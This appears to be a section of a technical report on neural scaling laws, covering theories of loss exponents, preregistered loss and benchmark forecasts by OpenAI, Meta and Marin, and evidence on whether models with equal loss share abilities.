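*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of scaling. One is variance-limited scaling, which occurs when the network gets wider and the dataset stays fixed. The loss approaches a limit determined by the dataset, and the gap to that limit shrinks as 1/width. This is because a wide network averages over many contributions, and the variance of an average is inversely proportional to their number. A poll becomes more accurate with more respondents for a similar reason. Variance-limited scaling also occurs when the dataset grows and the network stays fixed, and its exponent is 1 whatever the data are like.

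In resolution-limited scaling, either model size or training data grows while the other is plentiful, so the growing resource is the one that limits performance. The exponent depends on the structure of the data, and Bahri and colleagues derive it from the dimension of the data manifold. For very wide networks they can also derive it from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are to the network. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that the parameters of an infinitely wide network barely move during training under standard settings, so training is equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel. The kernel's eigenvalues rank patterns by how easily the network learns them. If the eigenvalues fall as a power law, the loss does too.

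*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) adds that the two kinds of scaling always occur together. The exponent for the scarce resource depends on the data, while the exponent for the plentiful one is 1, which the paper calls trivial. A measured exponent near 1 is therefore weak evidence about the structure of the data.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) analyzes a simple model trained on artificial data, which is generated from hidden variables whose spectrum is a power law. The data pass through N fixed random functions, called features, and training on T examples adjusts only how the model combines them. The power law in the features' spectrum extends as far as the smaller of N and T, and the model cannot learn the patterns beyond that point. The loss therefore falls as a power law in whichever of N and T is smaller.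 This matches experiments in which a small network stops benefiting from more data.

The main weakness of the kernel and random-feature models is that their features are fixed, whereas language models learn their features during training. Lavie and colleagues note that networks in practice often operate far from the kernel limit. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) extends the theory by following the spectrum through nonlinear layers, but those layers are still random.

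### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that what a network can learn consists of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. The ability to continue a numbered sequence is one example. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and a well-trained network learns the most useful quanta first. They also assume that the share of tokens on which the k-th quantum helps is proportional to k^−(1+α).

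If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a network can learn is proportional to its parameter count, N, so the reducible loss falls as N^−α. The scaling with data follows if a network must see a quantum in at least τ examples before learning it. Among D examples, the k-th quantum appears D × p_k times, where p_k is its frequency. The rarest quantum to appear τ times then has a rank proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), so the loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

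The following table shows how abrupt steps can add up to a smooth curve. It uses α = 0.5, so the hundredth quantum is needed one-thousandth as often as the first. It also assumes that a missing quantum raises the loss by the same amount on every token that needs it.

| Quanta learned | Reducible loss remaining | Share of the remainder that the next quantum removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.7% | 21.9% |
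| 10 | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.49% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.77% | 0.005% |

A network learns each quantum all at once, so the loss falls in steps. These steps would still be visible on a graph after ten quanta, but after 10,000, the next one lowers the remaining loss by only one part in 20,000, making the curve indistinguishable from a smooth power law.

Michaud and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. The network learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while its average loss fell smoothly.

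Michaud and colleagues' evidence from language models is weaker. They measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 for six models in the Pythia family, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall with a slope of −1.083 on log-log axes. To find candidate quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would push its parameters in similar directions during training. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The result is therefore consistent with any scaling exponent between about 0.04 and 0.44, a range that includes both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents for model size.

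The model proposed by Michaud and colleagues also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for model size. Hoffmann's published constants fit this fairly well. Their exponent of 0.34 for model size implies 0.25 for data, and the reported value was 0.28. In the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the exponent of 0.35 for model size implies 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.37. One likely reason for the mismatch is that Michaud and colleagues treat parameters and data as separate limits on the number of quanta, although they acknowledge that larger networks learn more from each example.

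"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports that the loss on most individual tokens improves at several model sizes rather than just one. It suggests that this may be because most tokens depend on many quanta (discrete units of knowledge or skill), but concedes that learning may simply be gradual.

Even if the model is right, predicting a single step takes information that the loss curve does not contain. The curve depends only on how the quanta's frequencies fall with rank, so it is the same whether the 5,000th quantum is a fact about geography or a technique for breaking into computers. A forecaster would have to know which quanta an ability requires, how often each helps in the training text, and how many examples a network needs to learn it. If an ability needs several quanta, the rarest would determine when it appears. For instance, a quantum that helps on one token in ten million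 and needs 1,000 examples would appear after 10 billion tokens. If a forecaster assumed that frequency but the true one was ten times higher, the quantum would appear after 1 billion tokens instead. Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast abilities by estimating these frequencies, but they did not attempt it.

### More features than dimensions

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that language models represent even the rarer features. A network represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the network's width. The width is at most a few thousand in the models they consider, but the vocabulary alone has more than fifty thousand tokens. Networks represent them all by letting the directions overlap, which is known as superposition.

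Liu and colleagues studied a small network that compresses a long list of feature values into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. They used weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights, to control the amount of superposition. With ordinary weight decay, the network kept the most frequent features and dropped the others. The loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, and its exponent was one less than theirs, as in the quantization model.

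When they reversed the setting to make small weights grow, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. In m dimensions, the squared overlaps of a unit vector with m perpendicular directions sum to 1, so the average squared overlap is 1/m. Doubling the width m therefore halves the interference, and the loss falls as 1/m. This held whether the feature frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law, though the exponent rose above 1 when a power law was steep enough.

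They then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Most theories of scaling have matched real language models less closely.

Comparing the prediction that loss is proportional to 1/m, where m is the network's width, with Hoffmann's exponent requires converting width into parameters. In the Chinchilla experiments, the number of parameters grew as m^2.52 because the researchers also added layers as they widened their models. The predicted exponent for parameters is then 0.40, while the measured value is about 0.35. On this account, the exponent depends partly on the designers' practice of adding layers as they widen networks. If they only widened them, parameters would grow as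 about m² and the exponent would be 0.5.

Liu and colleagues did not solve their model mathematically, study how the loss depends on data, or include errors that arise in the layers between input and output. Liu later argued in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that these layers mainly reduce error by averaging, which adds a part of the loss that falls as 1/depth. Since the number of parameters is roughly proportional to width squared times depth, the best design would then increase width and depth in proportion, giving an exponent of one third. This is close to Hoffmann's 0.34, but that value was already known, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

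### Exponents calculated from language statistics

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculated the exponent for data from two properties of a text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as a reader sees more of the preceding text. They assume that the remaining uncertainty falls as n^−h after n tokens. The second is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance. They assume that it falls as n^−c for tokens that are n apart.

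A network can make use of a connection only if its training data are sufficient to distinguish it from chance. In a dataset of P tokens, the random noise in such a connection is proportional to 1/√P. Setting n^−c equal to this noise gives the greatest distance at which the network can still detect a connection:

n* ∝ P^(1/(2c))

If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining loss is the uncertainty left after seeing n* tokens. Putting n* into the first formula gives a reducible loss that falls as P^(−h/(2c)).

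Cagnetta and colleagues tested the prediction on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| h, from predictability | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| c, from connections between tokens | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent h/(2c) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the reducible loss by about a fifth. When transformers were trained on growing portions of TinyStories and WikiText, the exponents of the loss curves agreed with the predictions within the margins of error. The agreement held for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on TinyStories and to all 8 points on WikiText.

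The theory also passed a harder test. It implies that the loss curves for different context lengths should fall on a single curve after rescaling with h and c, and to a good approximation they did.

The prediction has no adjustable constants, but it depends on trained networks. Counting every possible context is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated h from the losses of their largest training runs at different context lengths. Other types of network gave similar values, which suggests that h describes the text.

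The usable context in these experiments also reached only a few tens of tokens, a few sentences at most, while current systems can accept more than 100,000 tokens. In WikiText, the decay of the connections between tokens changes slope at around 32 tokens, and the prediction uses only the part before the change. If the theory is right, the loss curve should bend once the usable context grows past that point. The theory also does not cover model size or compute. Simon and colleagues concede that no framework robustly predicts exponents in advance across realistic settings, and that is still true, although there is now one clear success on a small scale.

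### Data or network

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) that scaling laws are primarily a property of the data. He compares natural data to a fractal, which has more detail at every magnification, and a network to a telescope. A larger network or a longer training run captures more of the detail already in the data, as a wider lens or a longer exposure would. He accepts that the network affects the constants in the power law, and that the loss of a poorly designed network may not follow a power law at all.

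Millidge first argued that a power-law spectrum in the data was enough to make the loss follow a power law. He corrected this in *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), using the example of a dataset of flips from many coins with very different biases. Its surface statistics can look like a power law, but a network that has estimated the biases has nothing more to learn. The data must therefore contain useful information at every level of detail. He added that the law appears only when the design, the training and the objective do not limit what the network learns. For example, a network that only had to label nouns and verbs could ignore most of what a text contains.

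Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law when the data do not. They generated sequences from random walks on a graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges, in which neither the edges nor the sequences follow a power law. Small transformers trained to predict the next node still had a loss that fell as a power law, which fitted the results much better than an exponential curve did. They then trained transformers on sequences that became steadily more like language.

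| Training sequences | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |

This contradicts the claim that scaling laws must come from power laws in the data. But the exponents for model size are close to the trivial value of 1 for the simplest sequences and decrease as the text becomes more complex, so the data clearly affect how slowly the loss falls as models grow.

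The exponent also depends on the model and how it is trained. For the random walks, counting how often each point follows another should give a data exponent of 1, but the transformers had an exponent of 0.75 on the same data. For web text, Barkeshli and colleagues found a model-size exponent of about 0.5 with the scheme behind μTransfer, which sets initial weights and learning rates according to width, and about 0.35 with the standard scheme. They call this evidence preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size. In Liu's small networks, changing only the weight decay changed the exponent.

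Cagnetta and colleagues propose a way to reconcile these findings. Physicists group materials into universality classes, whose members share the same exponents near a phase transition despite different microscopic details. Many deep networks may form a similar class, in which the data exponent depends only on the text and the network's design changes only the height of the curve. This would explain why Hestness and colleagues could shift their curves but not change the slopes. Shallow networks and kernel methods should fall outside the class because they cannot make good use of long contexts. A better class may also exist, since convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, can outperform transformers on some artificial languages.

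Millidge's claim is therefore plausible for current deep, well-tuned networks, at least regarding the data exponent, but it is too strong for neural networks in general.

### Behaviour under a complete theory of the loss

If researchers could calculate the loss exactly for any text, network and training budget, including the irreducible loss, developers would know how much compute each further improvement would take and could recognise a badly tuned run at once. They would still know little about behaviour in rare situations, because these have almost no effect on the average loss. For example, if a situation accounts for one token in a billion and a network goes from giving the correct token a probability of one in a thousand to near certainty, its loss falls by about 0.000000007. The usual difference between repeated training runs is about 0.02, which is roughly three million times as large.

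Developers can also change which abilities a network learns first. In Millidge's hypothetical example, the features of advanced mathematics might rank around the millionth in ordinary web text. Filtering the text and adding synthetic problems could move them to around the hundred-thousandth, so a network would reach the same mathematical ability with about a tenth of the resources. Forecasting that ability would require a theory of how particular parts of the data produce particular skills. The quantization model outlines such a theory, but no one has yet measured its quanta well enough to use it.

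These theories are even less able to predict a model's dispositions. A base model lowers its loss by predicting flatterers and blunt critics equally well, so a low loss does not determine which of them it will resemble when it talks to a user. That depends largely on post-training, and none of these theories has a variable for it. Millidge himself argues in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that clear scaling laws exist only for the relationship between model size, the amount of data from a fixed source, and the loss on more text from that source.

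## Forecasts made before a large model was trained

No theory yet gives the scaling curve, so developers must extrapolate from small models to predict how a large one will perform. The most convincing way to show that this works is to record a prediction before training the large model and then compare it with the result. A few developers have done this, mostly for the loss and sometimes for test scores.

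### Why the order matters

Researchers who fit a curve to finished models already know the results. They can try several formulas, drop runs that look odd and keep the version that fits best, often without meaning to mislead. These choices can greatly affect the result. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to five small models of the open Pythia family and extrapolated them to the three largest. A power law without a term for irreducible loss predicted a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.50 too low. Adding the term cut the average error on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, from 22% to 6%. For a second version of the family, trained on text without duplicates, the error fell from 22% to 10%. A forecaster has to decide whether to include the term before seeing the large models' results.

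Forecasters of test scores can also choose among methods. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares three ways of extrapolating how a model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, changes during training. The typical errors were about 13, 7 and 2 percentage points. A team that chose a method after seeing the results could report only the 2-point error.

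In a backtest, researchers set aside a large finished model, fit a formula to models trained with less compute, and check how well it predicts the large model's results. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies this method to Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, on a test where models have to write out their answers. The forecasts were useful if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the large model's compute. When the fit used only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

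A stricter test still is to train the large models after fixing the formula. *Predict before you train* (2026) did this with networks that analyse particle collisions. It fitted a formula to 136 combinations of model size and compute, none above 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much compute. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most.

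Forecasting is also easier once a run is under way. In one example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a language model received a small run's settings and the first fifth of its loss curve, and forecast the rest with an average error of 0.045. Assuming the loss would stay where it was gave an error of 1.24. So a forecast's value as evidence depends on how much of the run the forecaster had seen.

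### GPT-4's loss and coding scores

The best-known advance forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI could not tune a model of that size by trial and error, so it developed training methods that behaved predictably across scales and used forecasts to check them. Shortly after the main run began, the team forecast GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training text. They used none of the run's partial results and instead fitted a power law with an irreducible term to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The published chart shows GPT-4 very close to the curve, though OpenAI gives no figure for the error.

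OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems in Python. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most one-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. Each problem counts much as a token does in the loss, so a problem that a model never solves would contribute infinity. Very low pass rates also take too many attempts to measure. OpenAI therefore restricted the formula to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given a large number of attempts.

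The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. They registered their forecasts before training finished, using only information available before it started. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

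This is good evidence that developers can forecast how reliable an existing skill will become, but it does not show that they can forecast when a new skill will appear, because the method excludes problems that the small models never solve. The 15 omitted problems are where GPT-4 was most likely to do something its predecessors could not. OpenAI published the forecasts together with the results, so readers have to trust that the forecasts came first. It also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit.

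The report also describes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. The task, Hindsight Neglect, comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Given a bet's odds and outcome, a model must judge whether the bet was worth taking. The right answer depends on the odds, but a bad bet that happened to win can mislead the model. Larger models had been doing worse on the task until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the line through the earlier models would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement. OpenAI gives this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

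### From compute to accuracy in two steps

Meta forecast accuracy on ARC-Challenge in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It divided the problem in two:

1. Using small models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, Meta fitted a line that relates training compute to the likelihood a model assigns to the correct answer.
2. It then fitted an S-shaped curve that relates this likelihood to accuracy, using the same small models and the older Llama 2 family.

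Meta combined the two to forecast the score of its 405-billion-parameter flagship model, which it trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta calls the forecast quite accurate and says it only slightly underestimated the final score, but gives no figure for the error.

Meta describes this as an extrapolation over four orders of magnitude. That is roughly right for the first step, where the gap is a factor of 3,800. The second step used data from models closer to the flagship, which used only about 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model. A large miss was also unlikely because, near the top of an S-shaped curve, even a sizeable error in the likelihood hardly changes the accuracy. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on ARC-Challenge in 2023, and the post-trained Llama 3 flagship scored 96.9%. Meta notes that the method can forecast a score before pretraining begins, but does not say when it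 made this forecast.

Meta also used the small runs to choose the model's size and the amount of training data. The runs suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta chose 405 billion and 15.6 trillion.

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tested a two-step method on more tasks, using their open OLMo 2 models. They trained a "model ladder", a series of small models that together used about 1% as much compute as the targets, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. On four others, which often had noisier scores, the average error was 6.9 points. If guessing yields 25%, that is almost a tenth of the range between guessing and a perfect score. Because the error can vary this much between tasks, a single benchmark like Meta's is a small sample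 for judging the method.

### Marin's public forecasts

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before training large models, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. The clearest recent examples of such forecasts come from Marin, a much smaller project at Open Athena that develops its models in public.

Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Before training the largest, which has 25 billion parameters, the team registered a forecast of its final loss, based on runs that used at most one three-hundredth of the compute. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a forecast of 2.252 for a second model, which has 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. *Marin 535B-A23B launch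 note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the second model's final loss was within 1% of the forecast.

Percentage errors can make these forecasts look more precise than they are, because most of the loss is irreducible and any sensible forecast gets that part nearly right. A better measure is the change in training compute that would shift the loss by the same amount as the error. In the invented example at the start of this report, the loss at 10^23 FLOP is 2.00, of which 0.50 is reducible. A 1% error in that loss is equivalent to misjudging the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A 0.2% error is equivalent to misjudging it by about 8%, which is still impressive.

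Marin forecasts scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a two-step method similar to Meta's. Below about 10^21 FLOP, its models' scores stay near chance even while the probabilities they assign to correct answers improve smoothly. The models used for the Delphi forecast were below that level, so Marin had to estimate the relation between probability and score from other developers' models. This is possible only for tasks that some existing models can already do.

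Marin's third forecast was its riskiest. Open Athena announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that it had publicly predicted the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, while training was under way. By the six-operations rule, and counting only the 23 billion active parameters, the run took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 25 times as much as the largest Delphi model. It finished on 5 November 2026, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026), which includes a chart of the run marking an update to the mix of training data and two extensions of the context length. If a forecast does not allow for such changes, they may be the reason it misses, rather than the scaling law, and may also make it accurate partly by luck.

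### Failed forecasts and selective reporting

A developer whose forecast fails has little reason to publish it, because a miss can look like an engineering failure and a technical report reads better without it. No one knows how many failed forecasts remain unpublished, so the published ones can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Selection can also happen within a single project. Suppose a method has a one in four chance of coming close on any given benchmark, and a team tries it on ten unrelated benchmarks. The chance of at least one close result is 94%. If the team publishes only its best chart, readers will probably see a success even though the method usually misses. There is no evidence that Meta chose ARC-Challenge this way, but readers cannot rule it out from a report with one benchmark. OpenAI's account is more informative because OpenAI also reported the group of problems on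 which its forecast missed.

Publishing the number in advance, as Marin did, prevents a developer from quietly dropping a failed forecast. The forecast also has to be specific. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI company Magic, includes a chart whose dashed curve projects the loss beyond the company's largest training run. This projection can be tested only if Magic trains a model at a larger scale on that curve with the same recipe and reports the result.

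Even an honest record of forecasts would overstate how predictable networks are without intervention, because developers act on their forecasts, much as Hestness and colleagues retuned the runs that drifted above their trend line. In a retrospective on an earlier 32-billion-parameter model, Marin describes its policy as monitoring a run closely and changing it midway when the evidence warrants it. The model's loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and the team had to intervene. So some of the finished models that match their forecasts do so because engineers corrected them during training.

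### Forecasting a disposition

These forecasts cover the loss, programming, and multiple-choice or mathematics questions, but none covers a disposition. They also mostly concern pretraining, and Marin's Delphi models have had no other training. This may be enough for some capabilities, since OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. But OpenAI also found that post-training improved the model's factuality and its adherence to desired behaviour, and a forecast based on pretraining alone would miss these improvements.

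A developer could still register such a forecast, for example of how often the finished model will agree with a user's false claim on a fixed set of 1,000 questions. The developer would need to give a series of small models the same post-training and measure the rate in each. Some of the small models would probably agree because they could not tell that the claim was false, rather than because they tend to flatter.

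Post-training is also harder to specify in advance than pretraining. Meta, for instance, trained Llama 3 on human feedback in several rounds. If a developer notices after one round that its model flatters users, the developer will probably try to correct this in the next round, and the original forecast will go untested. To avoid this, the developer could forecast the rate of flattery after a specified first round and measure it before making any corrections.

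## Do models with the same loss behave alike?

A forecast of the loss can be very accurate and still leave a rare behaviour open. Suppose that a behaviour affects one token in a million, and that two models' losses on those tokens differ by 2 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one.) This is a large difference. It means that one model gives the correct token about 7.4 times the probability that the other does, for example 74% instead of 10%. But the average loss over all tokens differs by only

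2 × 0.000001 = 0.000002

The usual difference in loss between repeated training runs is ten thousand times as large as the behaviour's effect on the average loss. Marin's best forecast was within 0.2% of the result. At a loss of 2, that is an error of up to 0.004, or two thousand times the behaviour's effect. A 2-nat difference would have to affect one token in 500 to change the average loss by 0.004.

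A model can still learn something this rare. Meta trained its flagship Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which would include about 16 million examples of a one-in-a-million token.

The calculation shows only that such differences are possible between models with the same loss. In practice, abilities might improve together, in which case the average loss would predict nearly all of them well. Researchers have tested this by comparing models that reached the same loss in different ways.

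### Small models trained for long and large models trained briefly

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied six models from OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The models had from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and had all learned from the same text. The team tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

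The curves of average accuracy against perplexity largely overlapped for the different model sizes, so a small model and a large one with the same perplexity scored about the same. The curves of accuracy against training compute were further apart. At equal compute, smaller models did better than larger ones, except for the very smallest. Perplexity was therefore a better guide to accuracy than either size or compute.

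At a given perplexity, models of different sizes were also improving on similar tokens. The tokens they had finished learning early were mostly prepositions, punctuation and the like.

Xia and colleagues found an exception. They generated texts by favouring words that the 125-million-parameter model rated as more likely than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The texts were grammatical but made little sense, and larger models predicted them less well than smaller ones did. The researchers concluded that two models with the same perplexity do not assign entirely the same probabilities to texts. Scores on individual tasks also fluctuated much more during training than the average score did.

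### Tasks that stay at chance until a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a team from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained models on a fixed mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team tested checkpoints on 12 tasks, including trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics and exam questions. On each task, the checkpoints from all three models fell on a single curve when score was plotted against loss. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on at most 500 billion tokens, largely followed the same curves.

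On eight of the tasks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems, a Chinese exam test and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. All three models did no better than guessing on these until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. The team also scored MMLU and the Chinese exam test by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually, and the threshold remained.

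So the same experiment supports the claim that loss determines ability but weakens the case for using loss to forecast ability. If a developer's models all have a loss above 2.2, their scores on the four tasks stay flat, and the developer can't tell from them at what loss the scores will start to rise, if at all. The 28 smaller models were all in this range and scored close to chance on all four tasks. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with a higher loss cannot predict every ability.

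The value of 2.2 also depends on the text and tokens they used. In the OPT models, performance on one group of tasks improved abruptly once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1. The two numbers are close, but the teams measured loss on different texts, so this may be a coincidence.

Du and colleagues also checked four of Meta's LLaMA models, reading losses and scores off the published charts. Most points again fell on common curves. Early in its training, though, the largest model scored lower than smaller models with the same loss. The team suspected that Meta had smoothed the charts, but could not confirm this without the checkpoints.

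### Changes in the training data

Xia's models all learned from one body of text, and so did Du's. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked which parts of a training recipe the relation depends on. They compared over 6,000 checkpoints and fitted a formula that relates a model's loss on one text, x, to its loss on another, y:

L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach on the two texts, and K and κ are fitted constants. The text y was usually a set of test questions, and L_y was the loss on the correct answers.

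Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect, while model size, context length and training settings had little or none. Most surprisingly, replacing the transformer with Mamba, a network of a very different design, also had little effect.

However, a predictable loss on the answers does not mean that a model has a useful ability. The formula fitted Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge well, but Mamba never scored above chance there.

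In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this relation the perplexity–capability correspondence. They mostly assume it, citing Mayilvahanan's results, but they also ran a small check. They trained two versions of the transformer, which differ in where the network rescales its internal values, at sizes from 4 million to 134 million parameters. Accuracy on several easy tests followed the same trend with loss in both versions. This adds some support, but only for very small models and easy questions.

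Their use of the correspondence is also more modest than forecasting. If two network designs train on the same data and one reaches every loss with less compute, it should reach every ability with less compute too. A developer can then choose between the designs without knowing what those abilities will be. Lourie and colleagues warn that this reasoning fails when the developer changes the data.

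In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), Ge, Xing and colleagues trained two series of models with the same design on the same sources, but in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. The researchers also measured the average loss of existing open models on test material, and found that models with the same loss could score differently on MMLU and on BBH, a set of harder tasks from BIG-Bench.

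Ge and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which treats all tokens as equally important. They propose a separate weighted average for each ability, in which some tokens count for more than others. They fitted the weights to predict test scores, using 550 sample texts and over 50 open models. The mean squared error was around 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points. But, like Marin's forecasts of test scores, this method works only for abilities that some existing models have.

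### The same loss with different internal representations

Models can differ even when the data and the loss are the same. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this with artificial languages in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). Because they wrote the rules that generated the text, they could calculate the irreducible loss exactly and train models until their loss almost reached it. The models filled in blanks in a sentence instead of predicting the next token.

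To test what a model had learned, they trained a simple classifier on its internal representations and measured how well the classifier recovered hidden grammatical categories. The table compares three models on one of the languages, whose irreducible loss was 3.196.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
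| Training meant to harm the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

For the second model, the researchers added a training objective meant to lower its scores on the later tasks without changing the loss. Its scores fell by about 7 points on each task, while its loss rose by only 0.002. The lookup table, a hypothetical model that represents each sentence only by the correct probabilities for the blank, has the best possible loss but the worst scores.

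Among models with nearly the same loss, larger ones were also more accurate, by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on three artificial languages. Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues found that a second measurement, flatness, accounted for much of the difference. Flatness is how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. On a third task, the ordinary model scored 55.7% and the spoiled one 50.2%, and the spoiled model's loss was more than twice as sensitive to such changes.

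These effects were strongest close to the irreducible loss, and the researchers say that getting that close with real text is currently too expensive. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models with the same loss can differ than of how much current models do. It also tested representations through an extra classifier, while Xia and Du tested what models could do when prompted.

### The same recipe with a different random seed

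Every training run starts from random parameters and takes its data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. Developers usually train a large model only once, so they do not see what a different seed would have produced.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. The training examples had up to 35 digits, and the test examples had 40. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of models that could handle the longer numbers and one of models that mostly could not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size. But someone who trained only one model per size could see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump in scores, depending on the seed.

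Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they approximated this with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They took a model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on different mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

When 5% of the mixture was MMLU questions, most of the models scored almost zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some still scored near zero while others scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. The losses on the MMLU answers also formed two clusters at 10%, so the test's scoring was not the only cause of the split. The distribution of ordinary training loss had a single peak, with no sign of two groups.

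A model with 1.5 billion parameters reliably learned the format from the 10% mixture. This suggests that larger models learn it more reliably, although the larger model also made five passes through its data, while the smaller one made only two.

Random starting values also affect when an ability appears. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, a post from June 2026, examined the Pythia models, which are available with ten seeds at several sizes. In its simple test, a model sees a string of numbers and then part of the same string again, and has to supply the next number. Some models never learned to do this, and the others learned it at widely varying points in training. Larger models succeeded more often and earlier. All models of a given size had similar training losses.

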